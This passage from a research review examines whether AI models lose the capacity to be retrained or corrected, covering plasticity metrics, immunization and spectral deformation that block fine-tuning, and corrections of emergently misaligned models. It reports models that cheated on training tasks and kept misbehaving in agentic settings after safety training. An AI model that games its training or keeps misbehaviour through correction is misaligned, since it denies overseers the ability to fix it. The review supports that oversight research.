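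Heavier weight decay also lowered the weight norm, which fits the idea that large weights hinder learning. At a strength of 1.0, it roughly halved the rank of the matrices that determine which positions in a text attend to which. An alarm triggered by any fall in rank would therefore have gone off for the more plastic models. This is the rank of weights rather than features, so the result doesn't directly contradict the earlier findings on effective rank. But a low rank isn't always harmless. In the Llama-2 models, the rank of a second kind of attention matrix collapsed at strengths above 1.0, and performance dropped with it.

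Han and colleagues call the effect of weight decay on plasticity causal, but they call their explanations for it correlational because they could not change the rank while holding the features fixed. They also found that the more plastic models sometimes lost more of their earlier abilities during fine-tuning, so an agent that is easier to correct may also be easier to damage with further training.

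A similar experiment changed the curvature of the loss through the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate late in pretraining because this reduces the loss. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) kept it constant after warmup in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. These models' pretraining losses were 0.071 and 0.127 higher than with the best conventional schedule, but their average scores after fine-tuning were 0.3 and 1.1 points higher. Models trained with the conventional schedules had ended up in sharper regions of the loss. A poorly chosen fine-tuning learning rate probably doesn't explain the difference in scores, because Yano and colleagues searched a wide range of rates for every model. The schedule changes more than the sharpness, though, and the 0.3-point gain is small.

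### Making one task harder to learn than another

Model immunization changes curvature directly. Its purpose is to release a model that other people cannot easily fine-tune for a harmful task but can still train for other things. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, define success by the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. If the smallest curvature is above zero, gradient descent with a suitable constant step satisfies

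$$\|w_t-w^*\|^2\le\Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^t\|w_0-w^*\|^2$$

where $w_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps and $w^*$ the best possible weights. With a condition number of 10, this bound falls to 1% of its starting value in 44 steps. With a condition number of 189, it takes 869.

Zheng and colleagues consider a user who freezes the network's feature extractor, the part that turns inputs into features, and trains only a new linear layer on top. For a linear extractor $\theta$ and a squared-error loss, the Hessian for the new layer is, up to a constant factor,

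$$H=\theta^\top K\theta,\qquad K=X^\top X$$

where each row of $X$ is one input. All tasks share $\theta$, but each has its own $K$, which makes it possible to slow one task and not another. Suppose the inputs have two features. The harmful task has 4 and 1 on the diagonal of $K$ and zeros elsewhere, and the other task has 1 and 4, so both have a condition number of 4. If the extractor doubles the first feature, the curvatures become 16 and 1 for the harmful task but 4 and 4 for the other. The condition numbers are now 16 and 1. If both tasks had the same $K$, no extractor could separate them.

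Zheng and colleagues first tested immunization on housing data, where predicting the sale price stood in for the harmful task and predicting the lot size was the other task. Immunization multiplied the condition number by 18.9 for the sale price and by 0.053 for the lot size. The new layer then learned the sale price more slowly and the lot size faster, even though the program chose the best step size at every iteration. When they trained the extractor only to raise the harmful task's condition number, both tasks' condition numbers rose, by factors of 90 and 72. Resistance therefore spread to the other task unless training explicitly prevented it.

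The method also worked for all 90 pairings of a harmful and a harmless task built from handwritten digits. Results varied more with deep networks for photographs. There, the harmful tasks were identifying car models (Cars) and guessing which country a photo came from (Country211), and the task to protect was ordinary ImageNet classification.

| Network and harmful task | Condition number on harmful task | ImageNet accuracy before | ImageNet accuracy after |
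|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Cars | 2.4 times as high | 68.2% | 62.4% |
| ResNet18, Country211 | 3.3 times as high | 68.2% | 65.0% |
| Vision transformer, Cars | 7.9 times as high | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| Vision transformer, Country211 | 20.9 times as high | 81.8% | 83.2% |

The theory covers only linear models. In the experiments, the user never changes the extractor, but fine-tuning the whole network could change it, so the results do not show how well immunization would withstand ordinary fine-tuning.

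$K$ depends on the inputs but not the labels, so in the linear setting, the condition number for a set of harmful requests is the same whether the new layer is learning to comply with them or to refuse them. Training may not be equally slow in both cases, because its speed also depends on how much of the error lies in the flat directions. Still, a developer who immunized an agent against training on harmful requests might later struggle to teach it to refuse them.

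### Inflating singular values without changing the outputs

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models resist any further training. Their method, spectral deformation, multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices, so each matrix stretches some directions of its input far more than before. An extra layer next to each matrix shrinks the same directions by the same factor, so the two together compute what the original matrix did.

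A network with two weights shows why this interferes with training. Its output is $uv$ and its loss is $\tfrac12(uv-y)^2$, so the curvature along $u$ is $v^2$. Changing the weights from $u=v=1$ to $u=0.01$ and $v=100$ leaves the output the same but raises the curvature from 1 to 10,000. The largest stable learning rate along $u$, 2 divided by the curvature, therefore falls from 2 to 0.0002. The weight $u$ can still adjust quickly, because its gradient has grown too. But in a larger network with a single learning rate of 0.0002, a direction with a curvature of 1 would need about 3,500 steps to halve its error.

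Rosati and colleagues extended the first part of this argument to deep networks. The Hessian contains blocks of second derivatives with respect to the weights of two different layers, and some of these blocks have the form $ABC$, where $B$ is the weight matrix of another layer. The largest singular value of the Hessian then satisfies

$$\sigma_1(H)\ge\sigma_1(A)\,\sigma_1(B)\,\sigma_1(C)\cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2$$

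The two cosines measure how well the main directions of the matrices line up. If neither is zero, a developer can raise the bound as far as they like by raising $\sigma_1(B)$. In tiny three-layer networks, raising $\sigma_1(B)$ from 1 to 5,000 increased the largest singular value of the Hessian from about 1.5 to about 3,500 on average.

The last part of the argument, from larger curvature to slower training, uses standard theory. For plain gradient descent on a smooth loss, the number of steps that guarantees a small gradient grows with the square of the largest curvature. For the best gradient methods on a convex loss, the number that guarantees a small error grows with the square root of the largest curvature. Both are upper bounds on the steps needed, so experiments are required to show that a particular network will train slowly.

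When Rosati and colleagues raised the singular values from 1 to 50 in small networks, training took more steps. But they had set the learning rate in inverse proportion to the largest singular value of the Hessian, and that choice caused part of the slowdown.

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B after earlier training had suppressed its knowledge of biological weapons. Fine-tuning restored the knowledge in about 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. Rosati and colleagues then multiplied the top 25 singular values in each of five layers by 10,000 and repeated the fine-tuning with five learning rates and three random seeds. In every run, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubled within 10 to 13 steps on average. The model broke before it could learn anything, so the result was more a failure to train than a slowdown. Three optimisers that account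 for curvature could not avoid the problem once the multiplier was high enough.

Smaller multipliers sometimes had the opposite effect. One model, already made resistant by another defence, scored only 0.10 for harmfulness after almost 2,600 steps of harmful fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate. With a multiplier of 1,000, it passed 0.60 in about 40 steps without breaking. Rosati and colleagues explain that larger singular values can also produce larger gradients, which speed up learning as long as the steps remain stable. High sharpness can therefore accompany faster learning, so a developer using it as a warning has to compare it with the learning rate planned for the correction.

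### A barrier that behavioural tests miss

Before any further training, spectral deformation changed the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks by at most one point, even with a multiplier of a billion. Apart from rounding errors, the deformed model gives the same output as the original on every input, but ordinary fine-tuning breaks it instead of improving it. Testing its answers therefore cannot show how it will respond to training, as with the networks that Bakman and colleagues built.

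Measuring dormant units or effective rank after the extra layer would not reveal the barrier either, because the features there are the same as before. But the weight norm and the sharpness should both rise.

Spectral deformation hinders training on all kinds of data, beneficial or harmful, which Rosati and colleagues list as a limitation. It could protect a well-behaved agent from accidentally losing its safety training, but if the agent already had an undetected bad habit, it would also make that habit harder to remove. Rosati and colleagues also prove that someone who knows about the change can undo it, though doing so makes the model larger.

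### Ordinary and artificial changes

Models in use also differ in weight norm, attention rank and sharpness, because developers routinely vary weight decay and learning-rate schedules. Sharpness also changes during ordinary training. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* that it was very high just after the first update and then fell quickly in models with 93 million and 170 million weights. When they raised the learning rate to its peak within 16 steps, before the sharpness had fallen, the loss spiked and then stalled for a while. This is a natural, temporary case of the instability that spectral deformation makes permanent.

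Sharpness can also rise later in training. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that as models trained on more tokens, curvature grew along the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights.

This curvature helps to predict how much fine-tuning will damage what a model already knows, but a model that suffers more damage can still learn the new task better. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), sharper fine-tuned models tended to score higher on the task they had trained on and lower on general instruction-following, although both correlations were weak.

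Ordinary networks often have high condition numbers too. The artificial part of immunization is the pattern, high on one chosen task and low on another, which Zheng and colleagues trained for. Their experiments don't show whether an agent's daily work could produce the same pattern by accident, keeping familiar tasks easy to learn while making the examples needed for a correction harder to learn.

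Spectral deformation is artificial: it makes singular values 10,000 times their normal size and adds a layer that exactly cancels them. Weight decay would also counteract such an imbalance. In the two-weight example, the sum of the squared weights is 2 when both are 1 but about 10,000 when they are 100 and 0.01, so decay pushes them back towards equal sizes. Spectral deformation therefore shows that extreme sharpness can block a correction, but it is only weak evidence that the much smaller increases in sharpness during ordinary training do so.

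## Evidence from language models

Deliberate changes can make a language model very hard to train. Testing whether ordinary training slowly does the same takes more work, because researchers have to train a model for a long time and repeatedly test how well it learns something new. Most earlier tests on text used synthetic data, tiny models or only a few tasks.

### Eight languages in a cycle

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, researchers at the AI company Zyphra ran a much longer test on natural text. They trained eight models, with between 5 million and 314 million weights outside the embeddings, on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn. They used 5 billion tokens per language, or 40 billion per cycle. Each cycle used a new sample of text, and some runs lasted 48 cycles, or almost 2 trillion tokens.

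At the end of each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, then discarded it. The original never saw Vietnamese, so every test measured how well it could learn a new language. They chose Vietnamese because it belongs to a different language family from the other eight languages. They also restarted the optimiser for each new language, so a stale optimiser state cannot explain a decline.

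The score was the area under the loss curve during the Vietnamese training, which is lower if the loss falls earlier. Suppose two copies both start at a loss of 6 and end at 3, so that comparing their final losses would show no difference. If the first copy's loss falls in a straight line throughout the test, it averages 4.5. If the second copy's loss falls in a straight line to 3 over the first tenth of the test and stays there, it averages 3.15.

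Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The models with 5 and 12 million weights began to decline right after the first cycle, and the one with 83 million after the seventh. Before the decline, practice on the other languages improved the score by about 0.5% in the 53-million-weight model and by more than 1.5% in the largest. The decline begins when the harm from more training outweighs this benefit, so a network may start to lose plasticity before its score worsens.

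These effects are small enough for other influences to hide them. After training on English alone, for example, the 5-million-weight model scored 1.7% better on Vietnamese than after training on Russian alone. To locate each turning point more precisely, the researchers added tests after Chinese and German, which help with Vietnamese about as much as Russian does, and smoothed the results. They then fitted a power law,

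$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

where $P$ is the number of weights outside the embeddings and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline.

| Weights outside embeddings | Blocks before the decline | Blocks according to the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 46 |
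| 106 million | 62 | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 138 |

According to this law, doubling a model's size multiplies the time before the decline by about 1.8. The researchers conclude that the decline starts later in larger models, but with diminishing returns. The evidence for diminishing returns is much weaker than the evidence for the delay. With only eight models, the exponent has a standard error of about 0.10, which puts it less than two standard errors from 1, the value that would mean no diminishing returns. A straight line fits the eight points almost as well, although it predicts a model left out of the fit less accurately.

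The decline also happened without abrupt switches between languages. The researchers trained the three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and all three eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The 27-million-weight model fell below its first score after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when it trained on one language at a time. An agent whose work never changes much could therefore also lose plasticity, though perhaps more slowly.

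Learning a new language differs a lot from a correction, which replaces behaviour the model already has. Five billion tokens is also far more training than a few thousand examples of refusals. A model that takes slightly longer to learn Vietnamese might still learn those refusals without trouble.

### What happened inside these models

The researchers tracked the average weight size, the share of dormant units and the entropy of the attention heads. They looked most closely at the models with 12, 53 and 106 million weights, and no metric followed the decline in all three.

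Weights tended to grow during training, but often at the wrong time for a warning. In the 53-million-weight model, they grew steadily during the first seven cycles, while the model was getting better at learning Vietnamese. The 106-million-weight model began to get worse in the eighth cycle, and its average weight size then fell steadily until the twentieth. An alarm triggered by growing weights would have gone off too early for the first model and not at all for the second.

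Dormancy was a better warning sign in the two larger models, where it increased during training. Most of the increase was near the output. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units in the eighth of nine layers became dormant, and in the 106-million-weight model, nearly 80% of the units in the tenth of eleven layers did. But the 12-million-weight model lost the most plasticity of the three, and its dormancy stopped rising after the fifth cycle while its learning kept getting worse. A developer monitoring dormancy might have wrongly concluded that the problem had stopped growing.

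The attention heads changed just as inconsistently across models. Collapsed heads, which concentrate on very few positions, became more common in the 53-million-weight model and less common in the 106-million-weight one. Lazy heads, which spread their attention almost evenly, became more common before the decline in the 106-million-weight model but only after it in the 12-million-weight model.

The most promising early sign comes from the last layer of the 106-million-weight model, whose heads became lazy within the first few cycles, well before learning began to deteriorate. However, the last layer of the 53-million-weight model collapsed for several cycles and then recovered.

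The researchers say they found no "smoking gun". They did not report gradients on the Vietnamese task, so their results do not test optimization readiness. All the models used the same weight decay, 0.1, and Han and colleagues' weight decay experiment suggests that a higher value might have delayed the decline.

### Longer pretraining and worse fine-tuning

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that extra pretraining can improve a model yet leave it worse after fine-tuning, which they call catastrophic overtraining. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion weights, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction-following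 and about 2% lower on several general benchmarks. Its overall performance matched that of a checkpoint trained on half as many tokens. A badly chosen learning rate probably doesn't explain this, because Springer and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each checkpoint.

Springer and colleagues saw no such effect in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Both results roughly fit the power law from the Vietnamese tests. For a model with 1 billion weights, the law predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, and they saw one above 2.5 trillion. The law predicts a decline after about 9 trillion tokens for a model with 7 billion weights and about 10 trillion for one with 8 billion. They note that Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion. These are long extrapolations, since the largest model behind the law had 314 million weights.

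The two studies may also measure different problems. The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so later checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as in number of training tokens. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained their own small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They fine-tuned a 30-million-weight model from each run on six datasets and chose the fine-tuning learning rate that worked best for the new task. With enough extra pretraining, performance on the new task got worse for only two of the six datasets, while predictions of ordinary web text got worse for four.

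Overtraining therefore made these models easy to damage more often than it made them hard to teach. This risk differs from loss of plasticity because a developer's correction might work but damage other behaviour the agent had learned earlier.

Random noise had a similar effect. When Springer and colleagues added noise of a fixed size to the weights, it did more harm to models with longer pretraining. They explain this with a simple linear network that learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Suppose the $n$-th feature has strength $\sigma_n$, the network has width $d$ and the noise has standard deviation $\gamma$. Learning that feature changes the expected loss of the noisy network by

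$$\Delta\tilde L_n\ \ge\ \sigma_n\,(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)$$

Each new feature improves the network's performance without noise, but also increases the damage that noise in the weights can do. For a network of width 100 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 can then lower the loss under noise by as much as 3, while learning one of strength 0.1 raises it by at least 0.04. The network learns the weakest features last, so its performance without noise can keep improving while it becomes more sensitive to changes in its weights.

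### Learning rates and sharpness

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace this fragility to sharpness, which tends to rise when developers lower the learning rate. They estimated sharpness in the checkpoints of five language models by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. They checked this estimate against the true sharpness of a 14-million-weight model.

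For two of the five models, SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, the learning rate was constant for most of pretraining and fell at the end. Their estimated sharpness stayed flat until the learning rate fell, then rose steeply. In SmolLM3, the damage from later fine-tuning increased at the same point. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling learning rate, and not just the number of tokens, drives overtraining, but they acknowledge that their evidence does not prove causation.

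*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* supports the link with sharpness by changing pretraining. Raising the peak learning rate lowered the curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights, and so did using an optimiser that searches for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Fine-tuning then erased less of what the models knew.

However, a falling learning rate cannot be the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues' small models all finished with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were still more fragile. Longer runs do spend more steps at low rates. But the models that cycled through languages got worse at learning Vietnamese even though their learning rate stayed constant after a short warmup for each language.

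The learning rate during fine-tuning also matters. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion weights each at several learning rates and compared them at the same training loss. The models trained at higher rates had lost more of their general ability, and their internal features had moved further from those of the original model. One reason is that larger steps bring diminishing returns on the new task, while the features change roughly in proportion to the step size. For example, if the loss along a step is quadratic, going halfway to the lowest point achieves three quarters of the possible reduction in loss with about half the change in the features.

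Starting from a sharper checkpoint had the same effect as raising the fine-tuning learning rate. Rofin and colleagues recommend the smallest rate that still gives good results on the new task. This seems sensible for corrections too, especially when the checkpoint is sharp.

High sharpness is therefore a poor sign of lost plasticity in this setting. Rofin and colleagues describe sharper models as more prone to learn new features and to forget old ones. This partly agrees with the weight decay experiment, where the more plastic models sometimes forgot more. But Rofin and colleagues mostly report training loss on the new task and leave out test performance, so their results do not show how well sharper models apply what they learn.

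### Too much fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Developers often fine-tune a model on example answers and then improve it with reinforcement learning. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether too much fine-tuning makes the later reinforcement learning less effective. They fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, for either 2 or 32 passes over 100,000 mathematics examples. They then trained both versions with the same reinforcement learning, in which the model tried each problem eight times and was rewarded for correct final answers.

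| Model before reinforcement learning | Output entropy | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 0.184 | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 passes | 0.024 | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |

The scores give equal weight to five mathematics benchmarks and three tests of other knowledge. Before reinforcement learning, the over-trained model scored slightly higher, so a developer who chose by test score would have picked the model with less room to improve.

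Output entropy ranked the two models correctly. A choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.184 when one token has a probability of 95.5% and the other 4.5%. At an entropy of 0.024, the less likely token has a probability below 0.4%.

Liu and colleagues interpret the smaller gain as a loss of plasticity, by which they mean the ability to improve through rewards. The gain could also be smaller largely because the model lacked varied answers to learn from, as with Grieco and colleagues' robot arm. Liu and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by training both models on examples of some new behaviour. If both learned equally fast, the lack of variety would be the more likely explanation.

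Thirty-two passes is also extreme, and Liu and colleagues deliberately used a constant learning rate and no weight decay to make the effect clear. The effect was less consistent in a second experiment with Qwen3-8B, which they trained to handle customer requests. After reinforcement learning, the over-trained version scored lower than the moderately trained one on retail tasks (70.3 against 78.3) but higher on airline tasks (19.9 against 16.1).

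### Blending with the base model

Liu and colleagues then tried to repair the over-trained model before reinforcement learning. The first step was to blend it with the base model, the version from before fine-tuning:

$$\theta_{\text{fuse}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{over}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, blending halves every change that fine-tuning made to the weights. If fine-tuning had moved a weight from 1.0 to 1.8, blending would set it to 1.4.

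The second step resets the units that contribute most to the model's overconfidence. Liu and colleagues compared the two models' output entropy on a set of example answers and picked the tokens where it differed most. These were mainly logical connectives rather than facts or calculations. For each of these tokens, they estimated how much each unit raised the token's score, then returned the weights of the top 1% of units to their values in the base model. Many other reset methods use new random values instead.

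The repaired model gained 12.1 points from reinforcement learning, but 4.6 of those points only made up for the repair, which had cut its score from 10.0 to 5.4. Its final score of 17.5 was 2.6 points higher than the unrepaired model's and only 0.5 higher than that of the model with 2 passes. Most of the improvement came from blending, which reached 17.0 without the second step.

The final score depended on the amount of resetting. Selecting 4% of units for each token instead of 1% gave a score of 15.6, lower than with blending alone. Keeping more of the fine-tuned weights in the blend generally raised mathematics scores and lowered scores on the other benchmarks.

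The repair also worked less evenly on Qwen3-8B, raising the retail score from 70.3 to 77.0 but lowering the airline score from 19.9 to 17.5. The repair requires a copy of the base model, and because it weakens everything that fine-tuning taught, it could weaken safety training.

### A weakening output layer

Ren and colleagues tested their task-dependent metric, readout transmission, during long training. It measures how strongly a language model's final layer, the readout, passes back a task's error signal. They trained models on about 100 million tokens of biomedical text from PubMed and tested checkpoints along the way.

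Transmission fell for mathematics, programming and question-answering tasks outside the training data, but not for PubMed text held back from training. Later checkpoints were also slower to learn the three outside tasks, but not PubMed text. The metric therefore fell only for the tasks that had become harder to learn.

To test whether the readout was responsible, Ren and colleagues returned it to its values from before the PubMed training and then fine-tuned the model on each task. This recovered part of the lost learning speed. Resetting the last four layers as well added only a modest further improvement. They then compared how far transmission had fallen with how much the reset helped:

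$$D=1-\frac{R_t}{R_0},\qquad G=\frac{A_{\text{std}}-A_{\text{reset}}}{A_{\text{std}}}$$

Here $R_0$ and $R_t$ are transmission before and after the long training, and $A_{\text{std}}$ and $A_{\text{reset}}$ are the areas under the loss curve without and with the reset. If transmission falls from 4 to 3, $D$ is 0.25. If the reset lowers the area from 2.0 to 1.9, $G$ is 0.05. Across all models, tasks and checkpoints, the rank correlation between $D$ and $G$ was 0.83. On the three outside tasks alone, it was 0.73.

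This is the strongest link between an internal metric and later learning in these language-model studies, but it has two weaknesses. First, both quantities may grow with the length of training, so they could be correlated without one causing the other. Second, the area under the loss curve depends on where the loss starts. A model that has forgotten some mathematics starts with a higher loss, and its old readout may bring back some of that knowledge. Some of the benefit could therefore come from undoing forgetting rather than restoring plasticity.

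Restoring the old readout also discards whatever it has learned since. Ren and colleagues use the reset only to test their explanation and do not recommend it for deployed models.

Transmission also fell in four families of models trained on a broader mixture of web text, science, mathematics, code and question-answering. The speed varied by model, and transmission generally fell faster with larger learning rates. Weight decay made almost no difference in the PubMed runs, so a general shrinking of the weights probably does not explain the decline.

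In another experiment, Ren and colleagues trained a model with half a billion weights on three tasks in sequence. Its loss curves showed almost no loss of plasticity, but its output entropy on the later tasks clearly differed from that of a model trained on them directly. The output distribution might therefore change before learning visibly slows, although results from one small model are weak evidence that such changes give early warning.

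### Which metrics followed poor learning

The studies used different models and different kinds of training, and none of them computed all of these metrics on the same checkpoints.

| Metric | Training | Reading as later learning got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight size | Eight languages in turn | Rose in some models, fell for a long period in another |
| Share of dormant units | Eight languages in turn | Rose in two models, stopped rising in the worst affected of the three |
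| Sensitivity to noise in the weights | Longer pretraining | Rose, but followed forgetting more closely than failure to learn |
| Output entropy | Long fine-tuning, then rewards | Much lower |
| Gradient norm | Long fine-tuning, then rewards | Higher |
| Readout transmission | Long training on biomedical text | Fell on the affected tasks only |

Readout transmission did best, and it is the only metric in the table that uses the correct answers for a task the model has yet to learn. This fits Wang and colleagues' ranking test, where the metric based on the task's gradient came first. Output entropy also did well, but mainly for reinforcement learning, and the comparison uses very few checkpoints.

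The gradient norm result is the hardest for a developer to turn into an alarm. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the over-trained model had much larger gradients than the other model throughout reinforcement learning, yet its weights moved less and its score improved less. An alarm triggered by small gradients would have missed the problem.

Noise is one possible explanation, because it makes batch gradients larger without making them more useful. Suppose a model has a squared true gradient of 4 and a variance across batches of 12. Its average squared batch gradient is 16, and its gradient reliability is 25%. If a second model has a squared true gradient of 1 and a variance of 99, its average squared batch gradient rises to 100, but its gradient reliability is only 1%. Optimization readiness could therefore reveal when noise has made the gradients larger, but Liu and colleagues did not report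 it. The larger gradients may also have had another cause, such as the sharper loss they describe.

The optimiser can turn large, inconsistent gradients into small changes to the weights. AdamW, which Liu and colleagues used, divides an average of recent gradients by their typical size. If the gradient for one weight alternates between +10 and −10, the gradients nearly cancel in the average. With the usual settings, each step is about a nineteenth as long as with a steady gradient of 1, and successive steps undo each other. In their mathematics runs, Liu and colleagues also scaled down any gradient with a norm above 1, which further weakened the link between the size of a gradient and the distance the weights moved.

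An alarm for large gradients would also be insufficient, because the problem in Ren and colleagues' models came from a weaker signal reaching the earlier layers. Wang and colleagues cite earlier arguments that plasticity can suffer when small differences grow or shrink too much as they pass through a network. The size of the weight updates is no more reliable as a warning, since updates were smaller in the over-trained language model but grew in Lewandowski and colleagues' leaky-ReLU network as it lost plasticity.

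## Studies of corrective training itself

Researchers have also corrected misbehaving language models directly. Most of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. These experiments resemble continual learning in that a well-behaved model learns to misbehave through training, and its developers then try to train the misbehavior away.

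### Quick corrections

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which it gave malicious answers to some of 44 unrelated questions. They then trained it on good examples, four per step. After 35 steps on secure code, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, all from a single ambiguous case. After 35 steps on correct health advice, 0.5% were misaligned. About 140 good examples therefore almost eliminated the misaligned answers that 6,000 bad examples had caused, even when the good examples were about a different subject.

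The correction was less complete than these scores suggest. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. Training on health advice mostly stopped the habit of writing insecure code from spreading into other misbehaviour, but the model corrected this way was still more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. The OpenAI researchers add that other kinds of misbehaviour may be harder to correct.

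Their explanation for the spread may also explain why the correction was fast. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many separate features, to look for features that became more active after the bad training. One feature that normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters was more active in every misaligned model they examined, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour. If bad training mainly strengthens a character the model had already learned in pretraining, weakening it again may take little new learning.

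This feature gave some early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, its activity rose with as little as 5% bad data, while the model's answers became misaligned only at somewhere between 25% and 75%. The feature is a sign of developing misbehaviour, but its activity doesn't indicate how well the model will respond to a correction.

Smaller models may be harder to correct. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports on three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose harmfulness scores averaged 0.07 before any bad training. The version of the largest model misaligned with trivia data scored 0.18 after correction. The smallest model, misaligned with code, scored 0.21 before correction and 0.23 afterwards. That increase is tiny compared with the spread of the scores, so the correction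 probably had no effect. The scores don't show whether the small model failed to learn the good examples or learned them without changing its other answers.

### Misbehaviour that survives in a familiar setting

Dubiński and colleagues measured how much misbehaviour survived their much larger corrections. They asked the corrected GPT-4o model from each of three training runs eight questions, 100 times each. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, the models gave almost no misaligned answers. Adding a coding cue, an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, raised the share of misaligned answers about tenfold, to 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same instruction.

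A rate of 0.41% is only about ten answers out of 2,400. The correction probably removed most of the misbehaviour in this setting too, since similar coding cues raised the misaligned share from 20% to 65% in earlier experiments on uncorrected models. The remaining effect still seems real, because Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and with a different set of good examples.

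The corrective data were ordinary conversations, so they did little to address the setting in which the habit had formed. This fits the OpenAI result, where training on secure code did more than training on health advice to stop the model writing insecure code. A developer who knows where an agent picked up a habit can include examples from that setting in the corrective data. But a continually learning agent may have formed the habit over months of varied work, and the developer may not know which setting to include.

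The gap can be much larger for agents. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and others in which models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks then received safety training on chat-like prompts. The misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the models worked as agents.

In all of these cases, the failure was one of generalisation, which the plasticity metrics would probably have missed.

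### Correcting the same model again

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe answers to 6,000 financial questions. They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion weights. Some runs went from risky to safe to risky answers, and others from safe to risky to safe. Training changed only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to the network.

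Rao and colleagues first corrected a misaligned model with safe answers that were much longer than the risky ones. Misalignment fell sharply after about 40 safe examples, and a second round of bad training did not bring it back. When they matched the lengths, further bad training made the corrected model misaligned again. The model may have learned the length of safe answers as well as their content.

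Rao and colleagues conclude that rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. Their evidence is stronger on how long the correction lasted than on how fast it happened, because the model still realigned when they trained it on safe answers of matched length. The experiment doesn't refute the OpenAI result, which came from a different model and different data. But it gives researchers good reason to check answer length before describing a correction as fast or permanent.

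During training, Rao and colleagues recorded the gradient norm, which was lower in the safe phase than in the risky phases before and after it. The length of the safe answers might partly explain the lower norm, since averaging over more tokens makes the gradient less noisy. A developer who took small gradients as a sign of lost plasticity would have raised an alarm during a successful correction. The researchers also tracked changes in the direction of the adapters' movement. Earlier work had linked a sudden turn to the start of misalignment, but Rao and colleagues saw repeated turns whether the model was getting better or worse.

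In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained four open models of 7 to 9 billion weights on up to 390 harmful answers to misalign them. They then corrected two of the models, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, with fewer than 1,000 examples. The most effective correction was usually direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one, but it also lowered Llama-3.1's scores on general tests. Some corrections made answers less safe in versions of Gemma-2 that had resisted the harmful training.

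When Zhang and colleagues repeated the cycle of misaligning and correcting the models, both steps became harder and general ability declined. Of the language-model results here, this looks most like a gradual loss of correctability. Loss of plasticity would make training harder in both directions, but general damage to the model might too. Comparing the training loss across rounds would help distinguish the two. If the loss fell as quickly in the last round as in the first, the network could still learn the examples, and the problem would be in how it applied them.

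### Drift back towards pretraining

A correction that works at first may still not last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models are elastic and tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They treat a language model as a program that compresses all its training data, and derive a law like the one for springs joined end to end:

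$$F\propto |\mathcal D_i|\,\Delta D_i$$

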